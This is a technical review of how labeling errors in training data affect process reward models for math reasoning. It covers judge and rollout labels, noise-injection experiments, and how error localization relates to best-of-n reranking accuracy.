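| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 62.8 / 96.9 | 36.6 / 90.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 72.5 / 96.9 | 28.2 / 90.5 |
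| GPT-4o | 70.0 / 91.2 | 45.2 / 65.6 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 81.6 / 95.3 | 55.7 / 68.0 |

On Omni-MATH, Zhang and colleagues' judge passed 90.9% of correct solutions. If each solution has eight steps and the judge's mistakes are independent, that is a false alarm rate of about 1.2% per step. Yet the judge failed to locate the first error in almost two-thirds of the erroneous solutions. In some of these it flagged a step before the error, but because it raised so few false alarms on correct solutions, it probably missed the error or flagged a later step in most of them.

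QwQ-32B-Preview, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, found more of the errors but rejected almost a third of the correct Omni-MATH solutions. Judges therefore differ in whether they tend to miss errors or reject correct work, as well as in overall accuracy. All four models date from 2024, and current ones probably do better, but training sets from that period contain mistakes made by judges like these.

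Outside mathematics, researchers have checked judge labels by hand, though on small samples. In *PRO-Step*, Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) trained a PRM for models that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The judge was QwQ-32B, a later model in the QwQ series, which labeled 109,664 steps in 31,728 solutions. The researchers then labeled 50 solutions by the same criteria and agreed with the judge on 84% of the steps.

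The 50 solutions contain about 175 steps, at an average of 3.5 steps each. If the steps were independent, the 95% interval around 84% would run from about 79% to 89%. But mistakes within a solution tend to occur together, and if this reduced the sample to the equivalent of 50 independent cases, the interval would widen to roughly 74% to 94%. The 84% figure also doesn't show whether the disagreements were mostly missed errors or mostly false alarms. Because the researchers used the judge's own criteria, the audit cannot reveal flaws in those criteria.

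Kim and colleagues also had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 relabel 500 steps and got usable labels for 499. The two models agreed on 402 of these, or 80.6%, with a kappa of 0.61. QwQ accepted 274 steps and Claude accepted 255. These totals imply that QwQ accepted 58 steps that Claude rejected and rejected 39 that Claude accepted. If Claude's labels were all correct, QwQ would have missed 24% of the wrong steps and rejected 15% of the correct ones.

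Kim and colleagues conclude that QwQ has no systematic bias towards leniency. The split of 58 to 39 leans towards missed errors, but a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in twenty. Agreement varied by type of step, with a kappa of 0.82 for final answers, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for steps of pure reasoning. The last figure is based on 50 steps, and they attribute it to the subjectivity of judging whether a thought adds useful information. Agreement may also be low in mathematics, where most steps are reasoning, although the criteria there are less subjective.

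Kim and colleagues keep all the steps after an error because a later search can make up for a failed one. The judge labels each step separately, so one wrong label doesn't automatically make the later labels wrong.

*AudioProcessBench* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) checked labels from two judges, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni Plus. The labels were for a benchmark of reasoning about sound recordings, not for training a PRM. Two people independently reviewed a random sample of 200 solutions that the judges had labeled identically throughout, and they agreed with each other on the positions of the errors more than 95% of the time.

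Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that agreement between the judges is reliable. But the 95% measures how often the two reviewers agreed with each other, which doesn't directly show what share of the judges' labels they confirmed. The sample also includes only solutions on which the judges agreed, which are probably the easier ones. The figure doesn't account for errors that both judges and both reviewers missed.

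### Which labels lean towards missed errors

The evidence for a lean towards missed errors is strongest for general-purpose judges on hard mathematics. Expert labels show this lean in the model that Zhang and colleagues used, and the PRM trained on that model's labels was also lenient. Not all judges lean this way, since the reasoning model in the table leans much further towards false alarms.

Rollout labels err in both directions, depending on how hard the problem is for the completer. Most mistakes are correct steps marked as errors when the completer rarely solves the problem, and errors flagged too late when a strong completer usually solves it. This pattern is fairly certain, because *SCAN* found broadly the same thing for four completers and it follows from how rollouts work. The balance between the two kinds of mistake in a given training set is much less certain, since it depends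 on the problems, the completer and the rule for deleting steps.

Human labels are probably the most accurate of the three for solutions with a wrong final answer, but the evidence on the direction of their errors is the weakest. When two annotators disagree about a solution with a right answer, one may have missed a subtle error or the other may have objected to a harmless step, and agreement rates alone cannot distinguish these cases.

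## What happens when label errors are injected on purpose

Injecting label errors on purpose isolates the effect of label noise, which is usually mixed with other differences, such as a different set of solutions, when researchers compare PRMs trained on human, rollout and judge labels. Researchers start with labels they trust, corrupt a chosen share of them, train the same model in the same way on both versions, and test both models on uncorrupted labels. If the two models differ by more than repeated training runs normally do, the corrupted labels are the cause.

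Injecting errors on purpose makes an experiment somewhat less realistic. Even the "clean" labels contain some mistakes. If 5% of the labels are wrong and researchers flip a random 20% of all labels, a few flips repair old mistakes and 23% of the labels end up wrong. Injected mistakes may also fall in different places from real ones, since random flips don't depend on the completer the way rollout noise does. Plesner and colleagues caution that their noisy-reward runs preserved the signal because of the corruption rule they chose, so the result may not hold for faulty verifiers in general.

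### Flawed solutions labeled as correct

Only one published experiment seems to inject errors into a PRM's training labels and then measure how well the PRM locates errors. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) took 30,000 solutions from PRM800K, half fully correct and half containing an error. They discarded the step labels and kept one label per solution. Their PRM, built on Qwen3-4B, still scores every step, but training combines the step scores into one solution score that gives the most weight to the most suspect-looking steps.

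They then replaced 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the correct solutions with flawed ones and kept the label "correct". They left the flawed half of the data unchanged. This one-sided noise imitates solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

The miss rate m differs from the replacement rate. At 20% replacement, 3,000 flawed solutions are labeled "correct" and 15,000 are labeled "wrong", so m is 3,000/18,000, or 16.7%, and 10% of all labels are errors. The table gives the miss rate and ProcessBench F1 for each version.

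| Correct solutions replaced | Miss rate m | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 78.08 | 69.22 | 57.19 | 52.76 | 64.31 |
| 5% | 4.8% | 72.77 | 69.82 | 54.35 | 52.76 | 62.43 |
| 10% | 9.1% | 76.42 | 68.13 | 54.80 | 50.33 | 62.42 |
| 15% | 13.0% | 74.61 | 69.22 | 55.38 | 52.02 | 62.81 |
| 20% | 16.7% | 73.81 | 68.09 | 53.55 | 52.35 | 61.95 |

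At the highest noise rate, the average score is 2.36 points lower than with clean labels. The method keeps about 96% of its clean score, so Jia and colleagues conclude that it is robust to this kind of noise.

Most of the loss in score appears when the first 5% of labels are replaced, and going from 5% to 20% adds only another half point. The PRM with 15% replaced did better than the one with 5%. On GSM8K, the score fell by 5.3 points at 5% and recovered 3.7 of them at 10%. That recovery is probably due to chance differences between training runs, since more noise cannot explain it. Jia and colleagues report no repeat runs.

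The test set also adds uncertainty. GSM8K contributes only 400 solutions, so its F1 has a standard error of roughly 2 points, and the four-part average has a standard error of nearly 1 point. If the clean and the noisiest model made unrelated mistakes, the loss of 2.36 points would be about twice the standard error of the difference. The loss is probably real, but it could be anywhere from a fraction of a point to four points. Some of it may also come from the cut-off between correct and wrong, because Jia and colleagues used each model's own verdicts and did not choose a new cut-off for the noisy versions.

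They also trained an ordinary PRM on step labels from the same 30,000 solutions, and on clean data their own method came close to it. They did not inject noise into the PRM's labels, so the effect of noise on it is unknown. Noise could hurt it more than their method, because its labels count every step from the first error onwards as wrong. Marking a ten-step solution as correct when step 4 is an error would therefore put seven wrong step labels into training instead of one wrong solution label. Noise could also hurt it less, because the 15,000 flawed solutions that keep their labels would still show exactly where each first error is.

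Jia and colleagues do not describe how they chose the flawed solutions, which affects how far the result extends to real noise. If they drew them at random, the missed errors are spread over all kinds of error, and correct labels for each kind still outnumber wrong ones. The averaging view predicts little harm in that case, so the experiment supports that view without testing the objection to it. The injected errors may also be easier than real missed errors. Most flawed solutions in PRM800K end in a wrong answer, while the errors the experiment is meant to imitate occur in solutions with the right answer, where even human annotators often disagree.

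In a similar, older experiment, *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) trained models to assign a reward to every step of a simulated task from a single label for the whole episode. It swapped between 0% and 50% of these labels at random, with three repeats. On nearly every measure, the strongest model outperformed a simple baseline trained without noise until at least 30% of its own labels were swapped. Its performance declined faster on some tasks than on others.

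Li and colleagues derive how randomly flipping step labels affects the training gradient, but they do not flip labels in their training data. No published study appears to hide one type of error from a PRM during training and compare the result with random flips at the same rate.

### Random against concentrated mistakes in other models

The nearest comparisons use preference reward models, which give a whole response one score and learn from pairs of responses that people have compared. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the HelpSteer2 data set, in which annotators rate each pair on seven levels, from −3 (the first response is much worse) to +3 (much better). They corrupted between 25% and 100% of the ratings in one of two ways. "Random" noise replaced a rating with one of the seven levels, drawn at random. "Systematic shift" noise moved a rating up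 or down one level with equal probability.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each version and tested it on RewardBench and RM-Bench, which measure how often a model ranks the better response first. Guessing would score about 0.5.

| Ratings corrupted | RewardBench, shift | RewardBench, random | RM-Bench, shift | RM-Bench, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.843 | 0.843 | 0.654 | 0.654 |
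| 25% | 0.828 | 0.804 | 0.673 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 0.829 | 0.757 | 0.669 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 0.808 | 0.722 | 0.655 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 0.846 | 0.532 | 0.647 | 0.452 |

Random corruption did more harm than shifting the ratings at every rate. At 100% random corruption the model learned nothing useful, while shifting every rating did no measurable harm. At first glance, this contradicts the claim that systematic mistakes are the dangerous ones.

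A rating shift is very different from a missed type of error. The shift goes up as often as down, so across many similar pairs the mistakes cancel, apart from a small effect at the ends of the scale. It is therefore small random noise. Afsharrad and colleagues say that their model's learned boundaries between levels absorb the systematic bias, but these shifts leave almost no bias to absorb. The shift also never changes which response wins. It turns a rating of +2 into +1 or +3, and at worst it turns a slight preference into a tie. A missed error reverses the label, always in the same direction and only for steps of a certain kind.

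The two kinds of noise also differ in strength at the same nominal rate. A random rating lands on the wrong side of zero three times in seven, so corrupting 25% of the ratings at random reverses about 11% of the clear preferences, while shifting 25% of them reverses none. An experiment that compares kinds of noise has to match the number of labels that end up wrong, not just the number altered.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, comes closer to this. Wu trained two preference reward models on 160,800 pairs and swapped the winner and loser in a chosen share of them. In one version the swaps fell on a random 30% of the pairs. In the other two they fell on the 30% with the smallest difference in score ("hard" pairs) or the 30% with the largest ("easy" pairs). All three versions contain the same number of reversed labels. For the smaller model, DeBERTa, with five training runs per version,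 Wu reports how often corruption flipped the model's preference on test pairs:

| Labels swapped | Preferences flipped (%) |
|---|---|
| Random 10% | 11 |
| Random 30% | 20 |
| Easiest 30% | 23 |
| Hardest 30% | 40 |
| Random 50% | 44 |

Swapping the labels on the hardest 30% of pairs did twice the damage of swapping a random 30%, and almost as much as swapping half of all labels, which leaves no information. The second model, with 2 billion parameters and three runs per version, showed the same contrast between hard and easy pairs. Concentration alone does not explain the damage, because the easy swaps were just as concentrated and did little more harm than random ones. The result is somewhat odd, since one would expect reversed labels on clear-cut pairs to mislead a model most. Wu's description of the corruption procedure does not identify the model that measured the differences in score,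 so it is hard to tell what made the hard pairs hard. The hard pairs are also grouped by difficulty, not by type of mistake.

Wu's results also show that accuracy can understate how much label noise affects a model's scores. Randomly swapping 10% of labels lowered DeBERTa's accuracy on test pairs by only 0.9 points, and accuracy stayed above 61% at swap rates up to 30%. But the average gap between the scores of the better and the worse response halved at a swap rate of about 16%.

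A third comparison comes from ordinary text classification. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, trained a small model to pick an option for a message, such as the department that should handle a support ticket. They used 2,818 training examples and 1,065 test items. Replacing 20% of the training labels with another option at random lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, while replacing 20% with the option that models trained on clean labels most often confused with the right one lowered it by 7.4 points. Each figure comes from a single run. Khan and Misri also chose the confusable options from the clean models' behavior on the test items, which they say could exaggerate the gap.

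They also point out a missing control. Their concentrated noise differs from random noise both in assigning all the wrong labels for each option to one alternative and in using an alternative that is easy to confuse with the right one. They did not test a fixed but arbitrary alternative, so they cannot say which difference caused the harm. Step labels would have the same problem. A step label has only one wrong value, so the noise can only be concentrated on particular kinds of step, and labelers tend to miss the kinds that are also hard for the PRM to learn.

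### An experiment that would decide the matter

Researchers could settle the disagreement between the first two views with solutions in which they know the type of every first error. One possible source is the training set from *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026), which has 20,000 examples of logical reasoning with planted errors, such as confusing "and" with "or", leaving out a prerequisite or arguing in a circle. The type of each error is known because it was planted. But planted errors follow templates, which a PRM may learn to recognize more easily than natural mistakes.

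Researchers can instead sort natural errors by type afterwards. *Grounding the Score* (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to assign every wrong step in VisualProcessBench to one of five categories: misread images, faulty logic, calculation errors, wrong facts or formulas, and missing detail. Pala and colleagues also used a language model to classify errors. If the model put some errors of the hidden type in the wrong category, those errors would keep their correct labels, and the measured harm would be too small. Checking a few hundred sorted steps by hand would show how serious this problem is.

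Suppose the data contain 10,000 flawed solutions, and in 2,000 of them the first error is an unwarranted assumption. The researchers cut off each solution after its first error, so that each missed error changes exactly one label. They then train the same PRM on four versions of the data. The last column gives the score that a plainly wrong assumption should approach with unlimited data, according to the earlier calculations for uniform and type-dependent noise.

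| Version | Assumptions labeled correct | Other errors labeled correct | Expected score of a wrong assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 of 2,000 | 0 of 8,000 | 0 |
| Random misses | 320 of 2,000 | 1,280 of 8,000 | 0.16 |
| Concentrated misses | 1,600 of 2,000 | 0 of 8,000 | 0.80 |
| Deletion | 0 of 400 (1,600 solutions removed) | 0 of 8,000 | 0 |

The random and concentrated versions each contain exactly 1,600 wrong labels, all missed errors, for an overall miss rate of 16%. Concentrated misses teach the PRM that bad assumptions are fine, and they also remove most of its examples of bad assumptions labeled "wrong". The deletion version is included to separate these effects. If it did as badly as the concentrated version, the shortage of examples would be the problem, and developers could solve it by collecting more.

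To separate the effect of concentration from that of difficulty, the researchers would repeat the concentrated and deletion versions with other hidden types, including an easy one such as arithmetic slips. Three hidden types would make eight versions, and training each five times would produce 40 models, fewer than the 56 that Wu trained, although Wu's were smaller. A second family of base models would be worth adding, since tolerance to noise seems to vary between families. In reinforcement learning, *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that Qwen models tolerated up to 70% wrong reference answers in mathematics, while Llama models degraded at 50%. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) measured losses at noise rates of 20% to 30%.

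Researchers need to report results separately for each type of error, because an average can hide which errors a PRM misses. Suppose the clean PRM finds 60% of first errors of every type, and a fifth of first errors are bad assumptions. If concentrated misses leave the PRM unable to find bad assumptions but don't affect the other types, it finds 48% overall. If random misses cut detection by 12 points on every type, it also finds 48% overall. The first PRM has a blind spot, while the second is somewhat worse at everything and might recover with more data or a new cut-off. To show whether a new cut-off helps, researchers should report each PRM both at a cut-off of 0.5 and at one chosen on a small set of trusted labels.

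ProcessBench is large enough to compare PRMs by error type. It has at least 1,700 flawed solutions, and if a fifth of them fail because of an unwarranted assumption, that gives about 340 cases, enough to detect a difference of about 10 points between two PRMs. If the second view is right, the concentrated version should lose far more than that. Someone would first have to sort the benchmark's errors by type, preferably by hand.

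The researchers would also use each PRM for best-of-n reranking on new problems, and should record both accuracy and how often the chosen solution contains an error of the hidden type. The PRM's own scores cannot replace either measure. When Wu used models trained on randomly corrupted labels to choose among up to 64 responses, the model with half its labels swapped did no better than a random choice, yet the scores it gave its choices kept rising with the number of responses. Wu did not run this test on the models with targeted swaps.

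If wrong assumptions scored near 0.80 in the concentrated version, the second view would be right, and a low overall miss rate would be weak evidence of a data set's quality. If they scored much lower, the PRM must have learned from other errors what a bad step looks like, and consistent misses would do less harm than calculated. The result could well differ by error type, with scores recovering for arithmetic slips but not for wrong assumptions.

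A further pair of versions would compare injected noise with real labeling errors. The researchers could use rollouts to label the same human-labeled solutions, count the missed errors and false alarms, and then inject the same number of each at random into a copy of the human labels. Both versions would have the same m and f, so any difference between the PRMs trained on them would come from where the rollout errors occur.

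## Whether worse error localization means worse best-of-n reranking

A PRM can mark the wrong step as the error and still choose a solution with the right answer, so a drop in ProcessBench F1 doesn't measure how much label noise hurts reranking. When researchers improve only the labels, F1 and best-of-n accuracy usually both rise, but best-of-n accuracy rises much less. Among PRMs that also differ in training data and method, the two measures are less closely related, and the relationship depends on which model wrote the solutions.

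### F1 and best-of-8 accuracy side by side

*SCAN* compares published PRMs on two sets of solutions, one from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and one from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with eight solutions per problem for GSM8K, MATH, College Math and OlympiadBench. Every PRM scored the same solutions, and the lowest step score counted as the solution's score. The table lists these results with average ProcessBench F1. A greedy solution is the single solution a model writes by always taking its most probable next token.

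| Selection method | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8, Qwen solutions (%) | Best-of-8, Llama solutions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One greedy solution, no PRM | – | 66.7 | 47.1 |
| Most common answer, no PRM | – | 68.7 | 53.2 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 26.6 | 69.0 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shep | 28.9 | 68.3 | – |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | 31.3 | 69.2 | 57.4 |
| Skywork-PRM-Qwen2.5-7B | 42.1 | 69.3 | 57.5 |
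| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 56.5 | 69.3 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-SCAN-Pro | 59.1 | 70.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 70.1 | 55.4 |
| At least one of the eight is right (ceiling) | – | 75.7 | 65.0 |

The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels has about half the error-localization F1 of the one trained on human labels, but its accuracy is only one point lower when reranking Qwen's solutions. Choosing the most common answer gives an accuracy between the two. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B beats the PRM trained on human labels by 17 points of F1 and 0.8 points of accuracy.

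On Qwen's solutions, the two measures still broadly agree, with a correlation of 0.82 across the eleven PRMs for which *SCAN* gives both. Ten more points of F1 correspond to about 0.3 more points of best-of-8 accuracy. On Llama's solutions, the correlation is 0.34 across ten PRMs and −0.66 without the two RLHFlow models. With so few PRMs, one or two can change the result.

On Llama's solutions, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B came eighth of the ten, behind EurusPRM-Stage2, which has less than half its F1. A better error detector should have had more chances to show its advantage there, because Llama's solutions leave more room for improvement. One possible reason for the low ranking is that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B was trained on solutions from Qwen models, whose style differs from Llama's. Zheng and colleagues had warned that the model that writes the solutions can heavily affect best-of-n results.

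In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the two measures ranked three label sources in opposite orders. Human labels gave the highest F1, followed by judge labels and then the researchers' own rollout labels, but best-of-8 accuracy was 64.9% with human labels, 65.3% with judge labels and 65.9% with rollout labels. The differences are small, and none of these PRMs matched the 66.2% from taking the most common answer. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels was last on both measures.

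### Why a large gap in F1 becomes a small gap in accuracy

On many problems the PRM's choice makes no difference, because all eight solutions are right or all eight are wrong. In *SCAN*'s test on Qwen's solutions, the ceiling is only 1.1 points above choosing the most common answer on GSM8K, and just under 5 points above it on MATH and College Math. All the PRMs scored between 47.3% and 48.1% on College Math, regardless of their F1. The PRMs differ most on OlympiadBench, where the gap is 17.4 points. The one trained on Math-Shepherd's labels scored 42.3% there, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 47.6%. OlympiadBench alone accounts for 1.3 of the 1.8 points between their averages.

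Reranking also requires less precision than ProcessBench. A PRM must find the exact position of the first error to succeed on ProcessBench, but for reranking it only has to score a wrong solution lower than a right one. Suppose a PRM scores the four steps of the wrong polynomial solution 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2. It fails on ProcessBench because it places the error at step 4 instead of step 3. But if solutions are ranked by their lowest step score, this one still loses to any solution whose steps all score above 0.2. Strong completers tend to flag errors a step or two late, so this kind of label noise should hurt localization more than reranking.

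Noise that raises every score but keeps solutions in the same order also lowers only F1, because best-of-n uses no cut-off.

*SCAN* also attributes the discrepancy to the type of label. Rollout labels depend on whether a solution reaches the right answer, which best-of-n also measures, while judge labels identify particular wrong steps, which ProcessBench measures. This would explain why rollout labels did relatively well on reranking in Zhang and colleagues' comparison despite their low F1.

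### What happens when only the labels improve

*SCAN* includes one comparison that changes little besides label quality. The researchers trained two PRMs on about 100,000 solutions each, using labels from rollouts combined with a QwQ-32B judge, and cleaned the rollout labels first for one of them. The PRM with cleaned labels had an F1 of 60.8, against 52.5 for the other, and a best-of-8 accuracy of 70.3%, against 69.0%. Accuracy therefore rose about 1.6 points for every ten points of F1, five times the rate across the published PRMs.

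*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* trains PRMs on one set of 128,000 solutions in three stages. The first PRM learned from raw rollout labels, and the second from labels adjusted for self-correction. The third was trained for several more rounds, in which the PRM's own confident scores replaced some labels. Their published F1 scores are 30.4, 44.3 and 57.4. The table gives best-of-8 accuracy, averaged over GSM8K, MATH and two other math tests, for solutions from four sizes of Qwen2.5.

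| Solution writer | Greedy (%) | Most common answer (%) | Raw labels (%) | Corrected labels (%) | Corrected labels and further rounds (%) | Ceiling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 59.8 | 66.3 | 60.4 | 63.2 | 65.4 | 71.1 |
| 7 billion | 68.8 | 72.1 | 70.1 | 71.2 | 73.0 | 78.5 |
| 14 billion | 72.7 | 75.8 | 71.5 | 74.7 | 75.9 | 81.8 |
| 32 billion | 77.9 | 75.1 | 69.7 | 75.1 | 76.5 | 80.9 |

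Cleaner labels improved reranking in every row. When the 14-billion-parameter model generated the solutions, the PRM trained on raw labels selected a correct answer 71.5% of the time, less often than a single greedy solution was correct. Correcting the labels raised this to 74.7%, and further training raised it to 75.9%. In total, accuracy rose 4.4 points as F1 rose 27, which is again about 1.6 points of accuracy per ten points of F1. For the other three solution-generating models, the rate ranges from 1.1 to 2.5.

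Compared with choosing the most common answer, the final PRM is 0.1 points ahead with the 14-billion-parameter model, too small a difference to be meaningful, and 0.9 points behind with the smallest model. With the largest model, a single greedy solution beat every PRM in the test. That model's ceiling is also lower than the 14-billion-parameter model's, so its eight sampled solutions may have been unusually weak. Much of the benefit of cleaning in this study came from repairing a PRM that had been worse than using no PRM.

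A smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter PRM also improved at each stage. Its F1 rose from 26.0 to 32.4 and then 39.0, and its reranking accuracy on solutions from the 14-billion-parameter model rose from 70.8% to 72.7% and then 74.8%. At the last stage it matched the accuracy of the larger PRM trained on corrected labels, which reached 74.7% with a higher F1 of 44.3. F1 is therefore only a rough guide to reranking accuracy, even among PRMs from one study.

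### Missed errors, false alarms and the accuracy cap

Agrawal and colleagues base their claim that missed errors do more damage than false alarms partly on a theorem about an idealized PRM that accepts or rejects whole solutions. Let p be the share of solutions that are right, α the share of wrong solutions that the PRM accepts, and β the share of right ones that it rejects. The PRM accepts a random solution with probability

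$$q = p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\,\alpha$$

With many solutions to choose from, at least one will almost certainly pass. Best-of-n then picks one of the accepted solutions at random, so its accuracy approaches the share of accepted solutions that are right. If the PRM never rejects a right solution (β = 0), this limit is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,\alpha}$$

With p = 0.3 and α = 0.3, the limit on accuracy is 0.3/0.51, or 0.59, no matter how many samples are drawn. If the PRM accepts no wrong solutions (α = 0), accuracy approaches 1 for any β below 1. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that a false alarm "merely delays convergence", while a missed error permanently limits accuracy.

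The conclusion holds only when one of the two rates is zero. With both kinds of mistake, the limit follows from the same proof:

$$\frac{p(1-\beta)}{p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\,\alpha}$$

With p = 0.3 and α = 0.1, the limit is 0.81 without false alarms and 0.68 when the PRM rejects half of the correct solutions. The limit falls because false alarms remove correct solutions from the accepted group but leave the wrong ones in it. The same happens with every real PRM, since they all accept some wrong solutions.

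The odds that an accepted solution is right are the original odds, p/(1 − p), multiplied by (1 − β)/α. Raising the rate of missed errors, α, from 0.1 to 0.2 halves this multiplier, and so does raising the rate of false alarms, β, from 0 to 0.5. Agrawal and colleagues are right that missed errors matter more per percentage point when they are rare, but false alarms still lower the odds.

With only eight solutions, rejecting right solutions can lower accuracy as much as accepting wrong ones. If each solution is right with probability p = 0.3, at least one of the eight is right 94% of the time. A PRM that accepts 10% of the wrong solutions and makes no other mistakes chooses a right one 79% of the time. A PRM that rejects half of the right solutions and makes no other mistakes does so 78% of the time, because it sometimes rejects all eight and has to pick one at random.

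The theorem also treats all accepted solutions as tied, whereas real PRMs give graded scores and best-of-n picks the solution with the highest score. In the earlier example of uniform noise with m = 0.6 and f = 0.05, the PRM accepts every solution at a cut-off of 0.5, so the theorem predicts an accuracy of p, no better than a random pick. But the noise doesn't change how the steps rank, so with enough data, best-of-n with the minimum rule picks the same solutions as it would after clean training.

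Systematic noise is different because it changes the order of the PRM's scores. In the earlier example, plainly wrong assumptions outranked many calculations that were probably correct. A larger n then makes the candidates more likely to include a wrong solution that the PRM overrates. The limit that Agrawal and colleagues describe therefore fits consistently missed errors better than random ones.

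They also measured best-of-n directly, after retraining Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B to compare correct and wrong steps, a method they call PRISM. On PRMBench, the share of wrong steps it accepted fell from 69% to 47%, but the share of correct steps it rejected rose from 4% to 13%. If every wrong solution has exactly one wrong step and the PRM's mistakes on different steps are independent, the other steps affect right and wrong solutions equally, so the odds multiplier depends only on these two rates. With p = 0.3, the limit would then rise from 37% to 44%, or to 47% if the rejection rate for correct steps had stayed at 4%. Real limits are probably higher, since many wrong solutions contain several wrong steps.

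The researchers report that best-of-n accuracy improved by up to 33% after the retraining, even though average F1 on ProcessBench fell from 73.0 to about 72. On MATH, accuracy on erroneous solutions rose from 67.0% to 72.6%, while accuracy on correct ones fell from 91.1% to 82.0%. The researchers tested reranking on 100 MATH problems and on programming tasks, and the gains were largest for solutions by Llama, a model family that the PRM had not been trained on.

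However, the experiment does not test the theorem, because the theorem's limit applies to choosing the highest-scoring solution. The experiment added up the scores of all solutions that shared an answer and took the answer with the highest total. In such a vote, a right answer can win even if the PRM accepts many wrong solutions, as long as they are spread over different wrong answers.

### How the aggregation rule interacts with label noise

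*SCAN* shows how much the rule for combining step scores can matter. Its better PRM reached 70.1% when solutions were ranked by their lowest step score and 68.9% when ranked by their last. That 1.2-point difference is larger than the one-point gap between PRMs trained on Math-Shepherd's labels and on human labels. The other PRM reached 69.1% with the lowest score and 69.3% with the last, so neither rule is always better.

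Reranking studies also combine step scores in different ways. Zhang and colleagues multiplied them, *SCAN* took the minimum, and the study that followed labels through three stages took the mean. Their accuracy figures are therefore not directly comparable, even for the same PRM.

Of these three rules, only the product can reorder solutions under uniform noise. The minimum is still safer than the mean, because it preserves the ranking of solutions under any distortion that keeps step scores in the same order, while the mean is only guaranteed to do so if the same linear change applies to every score. Noise that falls mostly on borderline steps makes the change nonlinear, so the mean can then reorder solutions too.

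Suppose labelers make no mistakes on steps with q = 1, flip 30% of labels at q = 0.8 and flip 40% at q = 0.55. The learned scores are then 1, 0.62 and 0.51, so the steps keep their order. Compare two solutions of two steps each:

| Solution | True q of its steps | Learned scores | True mean | Learned mean | True minimum | Learned minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.62, 0.62 | **0.80** | 0.62 | **0.80** | **0.62** |
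| E | 1, 0.55 | 1, 0.51 | 0.78 | **0.76** | 0.55 | 0.51 |

The mean now prefers E, although D has the higher true mean. The minimum prefers D before and after the noise.

When data are limited, scoring a solution by its minimum step score slightly favors short solutions. Each step score then has some random error, and the lowest of many scores is more likely to be one that the error pushed down. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the minimum for a solution with ten equally good steps is about 0.15 too low on average, compared with 0.12 for one with five. The mean smooths out such errors, but it also lets several good steps hide a bad one.

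Weighted voting reacts to uniform noise in another way. A line with slope 1 − f − m and intercept m turns the total score V of an answer with k solutions into

$$(1-f-m)\,V + m\,k$$

The second term counts votes without regard to quality, so noise pulls the result towards the most common answer. In the polynomial problem, suppose five of eight solutions answer 20, each with a true score of 0.3, and three give the right answer, 24, each with a true score of 0.8. The totals are 1.5 and 2.4, so 24 wins. With m = 0.3 and f = 0.05, the scores become 0.495 and 0.82, the totals become 2.475 and 2.46, and 20 wins. That pull also limits the damage, because even a PRM trained on very noisy labels will do about as well as taking the most common answer. *SCAN* found that voting weighted by the minimum score beat the plain minimum for both of its PRMs, by 0.1 and 0.2 points.

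### PRMs that judge only the final answer

A developer who chooses PRMs by best-of-n accuracy alone may pick one that mostly checks the final answer. Zhang and colleagues found that existing PRMs give a large share of their lowest step scores to the step that states the answer. That step then decides the solution's score under the minimum rule and has more influence than any other step under the product rule. Such a PRM behaves like an outcome reward model, even though it scores every step.

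This behavior can help in best-of-n reranking when a solution reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning, because a PRM that correctly rejects the solution can lose a point. Zheng and colleagues report flaws in 3.5% of right-answer solutions from GSM8K, 18.8% from MATH, 32.2% from OlympiadBench and 51.8% from Omni-MATH. Newer models still write such solutions. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) found a reasoning error in 24 of 154 right-answer solutions to difficult physics questions.

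Detecting flaws in right-answer solutions can greatly reduce best-of-n accuracy. Suppose each of eight solutions has a 30% chance of a right answer, and 51.8% of right-answer solutions are flawed, as on Omni-MATH. A PRM that judges answers perfectly and ignores the reasoning scores 94%, the highest possible result. A PRM that detects every flaw accepts only sound solutions, and 29% of groups contain none. If it picks a solution at random in those groups, its best-of-8 accuracy is about 77%. This PRM would have a ProcessBench F1 of 100, while the answer-judging PRM would pass every flawed solution with a right answer.

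Under the theorem, every solution with a right answer counts as right, so the perfect error detector has a false alarm rate of 51.8%. At the GSM8K share of 3.5%, the same calculation gives 93.6% instead of 77%, so the two kinds of PRM would be almost indistinguishable on easy problems. The Omni-MATH figure exaggerates the penalty in practice, since a real PRM gives graded scores and would probably still score a solution with one small flaw above one that is wrong throughout.

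One solution that *SCAN* prints as correct is an example of such a case. The problem asks for all positive integers a, b and c with a³ + b³ + c³ = (abc)². The solution finds (1, 2, 3) by showing that c = 3 solves c³ − 4c² + 9 = 0, but a few lines later it states that the same equation has no positive integer solutions. A PRM that checks the reasoning should give that line a low score, but overlooking the error would help the PRM on best-of-8.

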